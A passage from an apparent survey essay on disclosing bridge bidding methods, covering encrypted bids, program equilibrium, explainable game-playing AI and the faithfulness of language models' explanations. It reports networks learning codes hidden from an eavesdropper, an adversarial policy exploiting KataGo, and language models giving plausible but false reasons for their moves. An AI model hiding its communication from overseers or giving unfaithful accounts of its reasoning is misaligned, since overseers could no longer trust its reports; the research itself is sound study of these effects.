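An encrypted bid, by contrast, is designed to be useful only to the partner. If disclosure is meant to let opponents defend themselves, even a complete description fails when they can't use it. Regulators already accept this kind of argument when they bar highly unusual methods from many events, however well a pair explains them.

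The three regulators don't say why they treat signals and bids differently. One possible reason is that defenders get keys more often than bidders do. Defenders can see dummy, and the auction may have told them a lot about declarer's hand. If declarer has shown 15 or 16 high-card points and dummy has 10, each defender knows their partner's strength to within a point. Declarer knows the defenders' combined points but not how they are divided. Without a ban, encrypted signals could become routine, while encrypted bids would remain rare.

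Encrypted bidding is also difficult to ban without banning normal conventions. Some players answer a question about kings by bidding the suit of their only king or, if they have two, the suit of the missing one. The partner can usually tell which is meant, but the opponents may not. When fromageGB asked about this, one player proposed that a bid is encrypted only if its meaning changes according to a key. Under that rule, a reply that always shows "zero or three" key cards would be legal, even if only the partner can tell which. A reply would be banned if it showed zero or three when the partner has the king of trumps and one or four otherwise.

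Signals raise the same difficulty. In the 2012 thread *Encrypted Signals*, a player pointed out that the existing ban, read literally, covers some standard leads. Many pairs choose a high or low card partly according to whether they hold an honor, and sometimes only the defenders can tell who has it. The ACBL charts therefore allow the type of signal, such as length or attitude, to depend on private information. They ban only changes to the order of the cards that depend on such information.

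The English Bridge Union's handbook for players, the *Blue Book* (2024), entitles opponents to know when each of a signal's alternative meanings applies, so defenders can't give a vague answer such as "it depends". The rule wouldn't expose a key, because "whoever has more spades signals normally" fully states when each meaning applies.

### Could self-play find encrypted bids?

Neural networks can learn to keep messages secret. *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Abadi and Andersen, 2016) describes training one network to send messages, a second to read them and a third to eavesdrop. The first two developed a code that the second could read almost perfectly, while the eavesdropper did little better than guess. However, the researchers gave the first two a shared random key. Two bridge networks would also have to learn to derive a key from their cards.

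The usual way of training bridge networks does little to reward this. Most of Winkler's conventions protect the declaring side from a damaging lead, but in double-dummy scoring the defenders always find the best lead, so a network trained this way gains nothing by hiding its weak suit. Such a bid could improve its score only if the network trained on realistic card play, in which the defenders have to guess.

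Encryption could still help during the auction, where even in this kind of training the opponents see only their own cards. For example, a bid might tell the partner whether the bidder is strong while leaving the opponents uncertain whether to bid higher. But ordinary self-play would have difficulty finding such a bid, because both partners have to change their strategies at once. The joint policy search of Tian and colleagues can test such changes, though it wasn't designed for secrecy.

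Tian and colleagues published a table of learned opening bids, but it couldn't reveal encryption because partners have no key before anyone has made a call. A search for encryption would have to examine later bids and take the partner's cards into account.

Suppose that an opener who bids four diamonds in Winkler's convention is equally likely to have the ace or king of spades. A developer who sampled these hands and charted the diamonds would find a control in about half of them. They might conclude that the bid gives no information about diamonds, although the opener's partner learns exactly what they want to know from it. "May or may not have a diamond control" would be true but would conceal the method. To disclose it properly, the developer would have to notice how the diamonds and spades are related.

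A developer could look for such relationships by measuring how much more a bid reveals to someone who knows the partner's cards than to someone who knows an opponent's. Ordinary questions about aces would also produce a difference, so the developer would still need to examine the bids this comparison identifies.

### Programs that read each other's code

Programs, unlike people, can disclose their strategies by giving each other their source code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

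One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who choose separately will normally end up with 1 each.

Now suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The programs match, so each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Here disclosure raises both players' scores, because each can make cooperation depend on the other's code.

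This program is fragile, because an extra space in one program's code would make two otherwise identical programs defect. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead used programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two such programs will cooperate even if their code differs. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust Program Equilibrium*, proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. Each program has a small chance of cooperating straight away, which keeps two of them from simulating each other forever.

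None of these programs has to explain anything to a person. A program could compare two files containing billions of network weights, or run the other network to see what it does, even if nobody could say what either network had learned.

Bridge programs could disclose their methods to each other in the same way. An opposing program with a copy of the network could work out what a bid means by sampling hands, without a convention card or a list of permitted statements. The bidder would have to keep its cards and any random draws private. Encrypted bids would remain unreadable because the key is in the cards, not the code.

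Access to the network would also give opponents more than Law 40 requires. They could practice against it as often as they liked and look for mistakes that a description of its bids would not include. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, whose network is public (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They trained an opponent to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of their games at superhuman settings, although it generally played Go poorly.

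## Can people understand and learn from machine play?

The laws of bridge entitle players to know what an opponent's call means, but not why it is a good call. Researchers have tried to recover such reasons from programs that play chess, StarCraft and simpler games, and a few have tested whether people play better once they know them. These tests are also relevant to disclosure, because even a true description doesn't help an opponent who can't apply it.

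### Michie's standard

In 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook by looking up the right move for every possible position in a huge table. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes machine learning pioneer Donald Michie's account of how Thompson invited International Masters to play the queen's side against the program. They couldn't win, although they started from winning positions. The table contained perfect play, but nobody could learn a method from it.

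In 1988, Michie proposed three standards for a program that learns. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols people can read. An ultra-strong learner teaches its rule to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the same data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo, the program that defeated Go champion Lee Sedol, in the weak class. A bridge program that could print an accurate convention card would be strong. To find out whether it was ultra-strong, someone would have to give the card to players and measure how they did.

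*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that Michie's highest standard "turns explanation into an empirical question". Researchers can answer it with a subtraction:

effect of an explanation = average score after studying the explanation − average score after studying examples alone

Stephen Muggleton's group, whose approach to learning lay behind Nook, ran the first such experiment. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, describes a test with 43 cognitive science students. The students saw a list of imaginary chemical reactions and had to say which pairs of substances were "exothermic". The hidden rule was that a pair was exothermic if exactly two reactions led from one substance to the other. This rule had the same structure as the family relation "grandparent", with the two types of reaction standing for mothers and fathers.

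One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule from examples. Thirteen wrote down an attempt, and only one was correct. The other 21 averaged 1.76 on a seven-point test with new pairs. They then read the rule that a learning program had found from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24. Practice could explain part of the gain, since this was their second similar test. But a second group, which received the rule at the start, averaged 4.33, and the difference from 5.24 was not statistically significant.

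Another of the group's experiments tested how the wording of a rule affects understanding. Seventy-eight students answered questions about family relations defined by short logic programs. Some saw familiar names in the definitions and others saw meaningless labels. Average scores were higher with familiar names on all four problems, although the difference was statistically clear on only one. Students who named a relation correctly also answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08.

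Bridge players already share a vocabulary for explaining their bids. Words such as "balanced" and "transfer" convey a lot of information to anyone who knows them. A self-taught network's categories have no names, and if a developer invents names for them, opponents have to learn those too.

### When an explanation makes players worse

An explanation can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people to play tic-tac-toe using rules that a program had learned. Three trials of the ordinary game with university students, schoolchildren and online workers showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed by the information.

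The researchers therefore disguised tic-tac-toe as the "Island Game", in which players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people notice that the winning combinations match the lines in tic-tac-toe.

Ninety online workers took part. The main comparison used 58 of them with middling scores on a first test, split equally between two groups. Both groups practiced on nine positions and learned which move was right. One group also saw a text and a picture that explained each answer using the program's rules. Everyone then took a second test with 15 positions, five of each type:

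| Position | The program's rule, in words | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete an island or a set of resources | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Make two threats at once and leave the opponent none | Better scores than the self-taught group (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one threat that the opponent must block, then reach a position that wins in two moves | Scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

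The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Because there were three types of position, there was a fair chance that one would produce a p-value near 0.03 by luck. The evidence that the explanations did harm on the hardest positions is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they helped on the middle ones. A separate trial with students at the University of Bamberg was too small to settle the matter, because its main comparison was between seven people and two.

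Ai and colleagues think an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window", where it is short enough to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move doesn't save effort, because looking for a completed set is just as easy without a rule. The rule for winning in three moves is too long to learn, with seven logical clauses. When participants described their own strategies, the online workers rarely covered more than two of these clauses and the students rarely more than four. The researchers suggest that people remembered part of the rule and played badly because they relied on that part.

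The limits of two and four come from small groups and one game, so they are only a rough guide, but they are far below what some bridge agreements need. The experts in Ventos and colleagues' study used 17 rules to define an opening bid of four spades.

People may cope with a more complicated strategy if they learn it in stages. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught an efficient sorting method to people with no background in programming. The participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Half learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort a jumbled one, and the other half learned the tasks in the opposite order. Some people in each half saw explanations of merging based on a program's rules.

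People who began with merging sorted better afterward. Some worked out on their own that they could divide a row, sort the parts and merge them. Explanations of merging also helped people adopt better sorting strategies. A bridge program's opponents could similarly learn its opening bids before its replies, but only if they received its bidding system well before the match.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial on finding faults in electrical circuits. The trial found that short explanations by experts helped people who had started out well, while explanations written by language models did no better than self-study.

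### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

All these programs learned rules in a readable form. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, instead stores what it learned from playing against itself in the weights of a neural network. The network estimates the best move and the likely result in each position, and a search then looks further ahead. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether this network had learned the same concepts as human players, although it had never seen a human game.

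The researchers used a method called probing. A network processes a position in successive layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for 100,000 positions from human games. For each concept, such as whether a player has both bishops, they fitted a weighted sum of one layer's numbers to predict the concept. They then tested the prediction on 30,000 new positions. If it succeeded, the layer contained the information in a form that was easy to extract.

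The researchers did this for every layer, at many stages of training. They used 116 concepts of their own and others from Stockfish 8, a chess program with human ideas written into its code. They also probed the raw position and an untrained network, to check that any success reflected something AlphaZero had learned.

By the end of training, the probes could predict many concepts well. They often did poorly for most of the first 32,000 of a million training steps, then improved quickly, mainly in the first half of the network's 20 main layers. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's assessment of a position from the difference in piece counts alone. After about 128,000 steps, the piece values this implied approached those in beginners' books.

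Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 of its games against the version from 16,000. Kramnik thought the main difference was that the earlier version misjudged the value of pieces in complicated positions. The version from 64,000 steps seemed better at judging king safety. The probes and the predictions of AlphaZero's assessments suggested that it learned these skills in a similar order.

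A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, not causes. The method also examines the network without the search, and can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. They also used other methods to find patterns in the later layers, but most of those patterns remained unexplained.

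A program's thinking may differ most from a human's in those later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may have discarded these concepts or combined them into something the detection methods couldn't recognize.

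#### A choice without a reason

McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, many experts consider a knight move and a pawn move equally good replies for Black. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90 percent, while the other two gave the pawn move 86 to 89 percent.

The comparison suggests that there is no reason for either network's preference beyond the accidents of training, though someone who studied only one of them might invent a convincing one. The same is probably true of many bids in a self-taught system. Yeh and colleagues' program gave the bid of two clubs quite different meanings when it was trained with different hints, and its results barely changed. Opponents can still use the meaning of such a bid, even if there is no reason behind the choice of that bid.

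### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probing can't find ideas that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, one slightly better than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They recorded the numbers in one layer of the network, *z*, after each move, and looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that:

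*v* · *z*(chosen line) > *v* · *z*(rejected line), after every move

The dot stands for a weighted sum, so whatever *v* measures is more present in the plan AlphaZero chose than in the plans it rejected. The method also handles plans that AlphaZero chose because they avoided something. Many lists could satisfy these conditions, so the researchers preferred ones that were mostly zeros, which were more likely to isolate a single idea. They called each resulting list a concept, though at this stage it was only a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

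Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns in human games did. It removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

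Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations, but no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
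|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a black pawn to advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advance weakened the black king, so White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been lost.

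#### How strong is the evidence?

All four grandmasters improved, but the study was small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error appears too low. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. No set of changes that fits this pattern and the reported average could have a standard error below about 0.3. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance, though by a much smaller margin.

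The experiment also had no comparison group, so it doesn't meet Michie's standard. Grandmasters who had spent the same time on other AlphaZero games might have improved just as much. Schut and colleagues recognize that the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves, but they think players this strong are less susceptible to that.

Their tests on networks suggest that some of the benefit may have come from better teaching positions, regardless of the concept they illustrated. The early version of AlphaZero learned more from positions illustrating a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, even when it was tested on random positions.

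Nobody managed to put the concepts into words confidently. The researchers described the concept involving the bishop as using tactical threats to achieve long-term goals, but acknowledged that this description might be incomplete. If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they learned them from examples.

A bridge program may also have learned to value hands in a way that doesn't match points and suit lengths, so any description in those terms would have many exceptions. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues propose showing opponents typical hands, which would avoid the need for words. The chess experiment gives some reason to think experts can learn this way, but the grandmasters spent a long time on each position, and even after seeing the answers they got about half of the new puzzles wrong.

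### Predicting what a program will do

Most people who have to deal with a program aren't grandmasters. Several studies have therefore shown ordinary participants a game-playing program (an "agent"), explained its behavior in different ways, and tested how well they understood it.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal and colleagues used StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and train soldiers. They drew a graph of causes and effects for the agent's actions, showing, for example, that more barracks allow more soldiers, and more soldiers destroy more enemy units. The software answered "why?" by following the graph from the action to the goal, and "why not?" by comparing the chosen action's path with the alternative's.

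The 2020 survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reproduces one of the answers. When asked why the agent didn't build barracks, its software replies that building a supply depot is more desirable because it leads to more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. A player learns the goal from this, but little about why depots matter more than barracks at that moment.

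Participants watched the agent with causal explanations, with no explanation, or with a simpler statement that an action was likely to increase a certain quantity. They then predicted the agent's actions in eight new situations. Four repeated a chain of causes from the training phase with different numbers, and four required participants to combine chains they had seen separately. The causal explanations led to better predictions than the simpler kinds. Most participants had little experience of StarCraft, so experts might have benefited less.

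A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), collected 240 explanations from 30 people, who watched StarCraft agents, predicted the next action and then wrote down their own reasons for it. The researchers analyzed these explanations for patterns that software could imitate.

*CausalXRL* (2026) describes a newer experiment with a harder comparison. Participants saw a position from a simple strategy game and chose the agent's next plan from a list. One list had eight options, such as building barracks and then training long-range soldiers. The control group could look back at earlier positions. The other group couldn't, but received a small diagram of causes. The experiment tests whether an explanation can replace experience of an agent's play. The second group's situation is close to that of a bridge player facing a program for the first time.

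#### Maps and bars

A saliency map is a heat map that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. Saliency maps are easy to produce and have been a popular way to explain game-playing networks, but their record in tests with people is weaker.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 non-experts, using a simple strategy game. The bars divided the agent's predicted future reward into types, such as points gained by damaging the enemy and points lost through damage to its own side. Only participants who received both maps and bars understood the agent significantly better than those who received no explanation.

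*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a test of how well people could predict where a neural network would move Pac-Man next. Some participants saw maps that highlighted the objects most important to the network, while others saw ordinary screenshots. Both groups predicted equally well. The researchers thought a longer tutorial might have helped people use the maps, but an explanation that needs a long tutorial is of limited use to someone new to the program.

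### Are the highlighted parts the cause?

A saliency map can also mislead the researchers who make it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how others had used these maps to explain game-playing networks. They found that the explanations were often subjective and that no observation could have proved them wrong.

A map that highlights parts of the game picture shows where a change would affect the network's output, but the researcher supplies the motive. Suppose the map highlights a ghost just before Pac-Man turns left. A researcher may conclude that the network saw the danger and fled. If Pac-Man had turned toward the ghost, the same map could have supported the conclusion that the network was chasing it.

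Testing an explanation such as "Pac-Man turned to flee the ghost" requires changing the game. If the explanation is right, moving the ghost to the other side should make Pac-Man turn the other way, and removing the ghost should make the turn less likely. Atrey and colleagues applied this kind of test to three types of saliency map on Atari games. They concluded that the maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them.

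In 2025, Schut and colleagues repeated the criticism that explanations based on saliency maps can be impossible to disprove and open to bias, and added that the maps can lead to incorrect results. They also objected that a map relates one action to its immediate input, so it doesn't easily reveal an idea that many positions share. Causal graphs such as Madumal and colleagues' are easier to test, because each arrow represents a prediction about what will happen if somebody changes the quantity at its start. However, the graph's designers can still draw the arrows incorrectly.

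In bridge, a developer can easily make such changes. If a map suggests that a network opened one spade because of the king of spades, the developer can replace the king with a small spade and see whether the network still opens. They can repeat this on thousands of hands in which the other cards differ. The results would show how much the king affects the network's choice, but not what the bid means.

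### An explanation for someone with seconds to use it

People in most of these experiments had time to study before the test. A bridge player who asks about a bid during the auction has a few seconds, and must remember the answer and combine it with their own 13 cards. The limits Ai and colleagues observed in the Island Game are therefore more likely too generous for bridge players than too strict.

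An opening of two diamonds that shows either a weak hand with six hearts or a strong balanced hand would probably fit within these limits, because explaining it takes two clauses in words every player knows. The full definition of the four-spade opening wouldn't fit. An opponent would do better with "at least seven spades and at most 10 points" and a figure for how often that description is wrong. The Island Game results suggest that an opponent who gets too long an answer may remember only part of it and bid worse than if they had not asked.

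Longer material is best provided in the weeks before a match. Entrants in the computer championship received their opponents' convention cards a month ahead, and human players with that much time could study sample hands much as the grandmasters studied puzzles. They could also learn the system's general aims, such as opening weak hands to take away the opponents' bidding space. Knowing these aims might help them guess what a bid means in an auction that the card doesn't cover. The developer would first need to check such guesses against the network's actual bids, since a plausible explanation may be false.

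Participants in the experiments saw a situation and chose or predicted an action, but a bridge opponent has to infer the hidden cards from the action, which the experiments didn't test. Michie's comparison could easily be adapted to test this. Researchers could show several groups of players the same auctions by a self-taught program and give each group a different form of explanation or none. The players would estimate the bidder's strength and suit lengths, then choose their own calls, all within the normal time. Scoring those calls in IMPs would show which explanation helped and whether any did harm.

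## Can language models supply true explanations of play?

Language models are neural networks trained to continue text, including a great deal of text about bridge, and they can write an explanation of a bid in seconds. A developer could have a language model play the game and give its reasons, or have it describe how another program plays. In both cases, the model may produce a convincing explanation from what people have written about the game, whether or not it fits the play.

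### How well language models play

The available evidence for bridge is old. In *Can we get ChatGPT to play a hand of bridge?*, a thread on Bridge Base Online's forum, a player invited ChatGPT to use its favorite bidding system with a copy of itself as partner. ChatGPT replied that it had no favorite and suggested Standard American. It correctly said that one spade in that system shows at least 12 high-card points and five spades.

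Models that knew the bidding system didn't necessarily follow it. In another thread, *team match chatgpt versus bart* (2023), a player reports that ChatGPT held seven hearts but described its hand as balanced, then opened one diamond as its longest suit because it had six clubs. The player thought it bid more or less at random. Those models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a current one.

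Chess has much better figures. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several language models play 32 games each against chess engines. They estimated the models' ratings on the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 at fast chess. They also gave each model 1,000 positions from human games and asked for the best move and the moves it expected to follow. They counted a move as a mistake if it cut the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percent compared with the best move.

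| Model | Estimated rating | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN (built by Bhaskar and colleagues) | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% |

The two best general-purpose models play like strong amateurs, though ratings from 32 games are rough. Their explanations are weaker than their moves. A model justifies a move in large part by the line it expects to follow, and when Gemini or Sol chose a sound first move, the rest of the line still contained a mistake about 30% of the time.

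*chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) rates the models' chess lower, describing it as "novice-level". It measures how well they track the board, on a scale where anyone who knows the rules scores about 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. A rating above 2000 is far above novice level, so the two tests probably present the game differently. A model may do much better if it receives the full position before every move.

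In poker, language models are further behind specialist programs. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested leading models without special training at two-player poker against a program that plays close to the optimal strategy. All the models played far worse than the program.

### Why a fluent reason can be false

A language model produces text one fragment at a time, choosing each from probabilities that its network calculates from everything written so far. It generates both its move and its reason this way, but no step copies the calculation behind the move into the explanation. If the move comes first, the model only needs to write a plausible justification for it. A reason written before the move can influence it, but the network may already favor a particular move and produce a reason that leads to it.

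A stated reason can be wrong about the game or about why the player made the move. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. GPT-4o's stated reason for favoring a fold with a king and a ten was that the hand was weak, although it had about a 60 percent chance of winning. That reason was wrong, but it may well have been why the model favored folding. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, correctly reasoned that a ten and a three were weak and that folding was best, but then raised.

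To measure these faults, Dai and colleagues had another language model score 20 written explanations from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. In a simplified form of poker, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.18 for getting the facts right but 1.53 for acting as its reasoning implied. The larger o4-mini scored 1.56 and 1.85. So the models usually acted in line with their stated reasons, even when those reasons were badly wrong. This agreement is only weak evidence that the reasons caused the actions, because a model that justifies a choice it has already made will also score well.

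Reasons can also be too vague to test. In Liar's Poker, players make rising bids about how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 bid by a fixed method based on probabilities, but described those probabilities loosely and didn't state the calculation its bids needed. An opponent couldn't have worked out from its reasons when it would bid.

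Bridge opponents need only a statement that matches the player's bids, even if the reason it gives is foolish. One recent experiment comes close to testing for such a match.

### Recovering a move from its explanation

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, asked language models to solve 200 chess endgame puzzles and explain their moves. Software then deleted every direct mention of the move from each explanation. A second model had to identify the chosen move from the position and the remaining text. If the explanation contained the real reasons for the move, they should help the second model identify it.

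GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations in the main test. Another copy of the same model read them and identified the chosen move 38 to 40 percent of the time, but the puzzle's correct solution only 6 to 9 percent of the time. The explanations were therefore a better guide to the model's move than to the correct solution.

The 40 percent looks less impressive with different readers. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 found the chosen move in less than 10 percent of cases. A copy of GPT-4.1-mini might often pick the same move just from looking at the same board, which would explain much of the gap. For the other two readers, Parfenova measured how much the board alone told them, using 50 of the puzzles:

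| What the reader received | Llama 3.3 found the chosen move | Qwen3 found the chosen move |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and explanation, with the move deleted | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Almost all the useful information was in the name of the move. The reasons added only about one to three percentage points, which could be chance. The gain was small partly because the readers often failed to return any readable move when the name was missing. A strong chess player might have learned more from the same text.

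Parfenova also found that irrelevant explanations can make a model rank moves less accurately. Qwen2.5 ranked all the legal moves in each of the 50 positions, and with no explanation it put the correct move among its top three in about 40 percent of them. After it received a short explanation written for a different puzzle, the figure fell from 42 to 26 percent. With a longer, calculation-style explanation, it fell from 40 to 22 percent. So written reasoning affects how a model ranks moves even when the reasoning is about a different position.

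Familiar chess language in an explanation was a poor guide to whether the move was correct. In pawn endings, readers worked out the chosen move 55 percent of the time when the explanation mentioned an expected theme, such as a passed pawn, and 26 percent when it didn't. But the moves were correct in 14 percent of the first group and 11 percent of the second. Confident explanations from a bridge model that mention "balanced hands" and "support for partner" might also be easy to follow but wrong just as often.

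These older models solved few of the puzzles. Stronger models may more often give reasons that identify their moves, but the method would work equally well on them. It would also work for bridge, where someone could delete the name of the call from a model's explanation and ask an expert which call the rest describes.

### Reasons that come from analysis

Bhaskar and colleagues tried to tie a model's reasons more closely to its play. They connected a small language model to Leela, a powerful chess network, so it could use Leela's internal numbers while writing. They trained the language model first on simple questions, such as which pieces could give check, then on sample explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol.

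After that, the model learned from its own analysis. For each position, it named three promising moves and explained the position that followed each one. Another language model merged the three explanations into an account of the original position, including why one move was best and what was wrong with the others. The researchers trained the model on the merged accounts and repeated the process seven times. The model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, and they named the resulting model QUEEN.

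An objection such as "this loses a rook" therefore has some basis, because it began as an analysis of the position after the move. But the researchers discarded a merged account only if a chess engine found its line illegal or worse than the original one. They did not check whether the surrounding prose was accurate.

That prose remained the weak point. QUEEN was the strongest player in the test, but GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave it 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts. Two much weaker players scored higher, Gemini with 3.30 and Sol itself with 3.61. Sol may have favored its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept the criticism. They say that QUEEN can describe patterns that aren't on the board, and that merging can carry these errors from one round of training to the next.

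The researchers also tested whether QUEEN was copying Leela's move and then adding an explanation. They collected 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. This makes plain copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still be picking its own move first and finding reasons afterward.

### Describing another program's play

A language model can also describe a policy that it had no part in. Researchers usually record a program's games, convert the situations and actions into text, ask a language model for a summary, and test the summary.

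*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to summarise how seven agents behaved in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to pick up a key and unlock a door. The researchers recorded 50 episodes per agent. Simple software turned each observation into a sentence about what the agent could see, and each action into a phrase such as "turn left". The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the whole log and a description of the task, and asked it for the main patterns. It wrote ten summaries. They measured how similar these were in meaning and kept a moderately typical one, hoping to avoid both bland generalities and odd details.

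Six researchers with experience of training such agents judged the summaries' accuracy. Each watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summary. They then scored each point in the machine's summary that they hadn't mentioned, giving 1 if it matched what they had seen, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it didn't. The machine's summaries averaged 0.82 and covered 81 percent of what the experts had noticed. All the experts rejected one plausible-sounding claim, that an agent navigating to a goal "frequently checks for walls".

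A score of 0.82 would be poor for a convention card. The test is also looser than bridge requires, because the experts compared the summary with a short video rather than with the agent's policy. One claim in the summary was easy to check. It said that one agent took 15 to 25 steps on average, and the true average over 500 episodes was 20.

In a separate study, three quarters of the 192 participants preferred the written summary to a video of highlights. But readers were no better than viewers at identifying the agent that a summary described. For one of the three agents, readers were more confident but not significantly more accurate. One participant liked that the text explained why an agent turned at odd moments. That explanation was a guess, because GPT-4 Turbo had only been given a log of what the agent observed and did.

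### Putting a chess engine into words

Chess commentators face a similar task, because an engine gives strong moves and numbers but no reasons. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes a method that extracts concepts such as king safety from a chess network and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write a comment. According to Parfenova, the tests of this method rated how informative and well written the comments were. A comment can rate highly on both measures without matching what the engine calculated.

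Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, used a stricter test, in which a description is good if a player who follows it plays well. They took 100 puzzles and had an engine work out the best move at each turn, allowing for the opponent's three best replies. A language model, o3, turned this tree of moves into a short text. Another player was given the text and attempted the puzzle. At each turn, software tried three replies and continued with the one the player handled worst. The score was the chance of winning from the final position.

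With o3 also playing, the average was 0.62 without help, 0.81 with the text and 0.85 with the engine's tree. Perfect play would have scored 0.88. The text therefore kept most of what the tree contained. A list of the relevant concepts, such as "fork", didn't help o3, which averaged 0.61 with it.

When o3 had only the list of concepts to work from, its texts still raised the score of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, from 0.20 to 0.48. Cui and colleagues read the texts and found that o3 had added concrete moves from its own knowledge of chess. Such additions are helpful in a lesson, but they would be a problem in disclosure, where a description of someone else's bidding system would then contain invented details.

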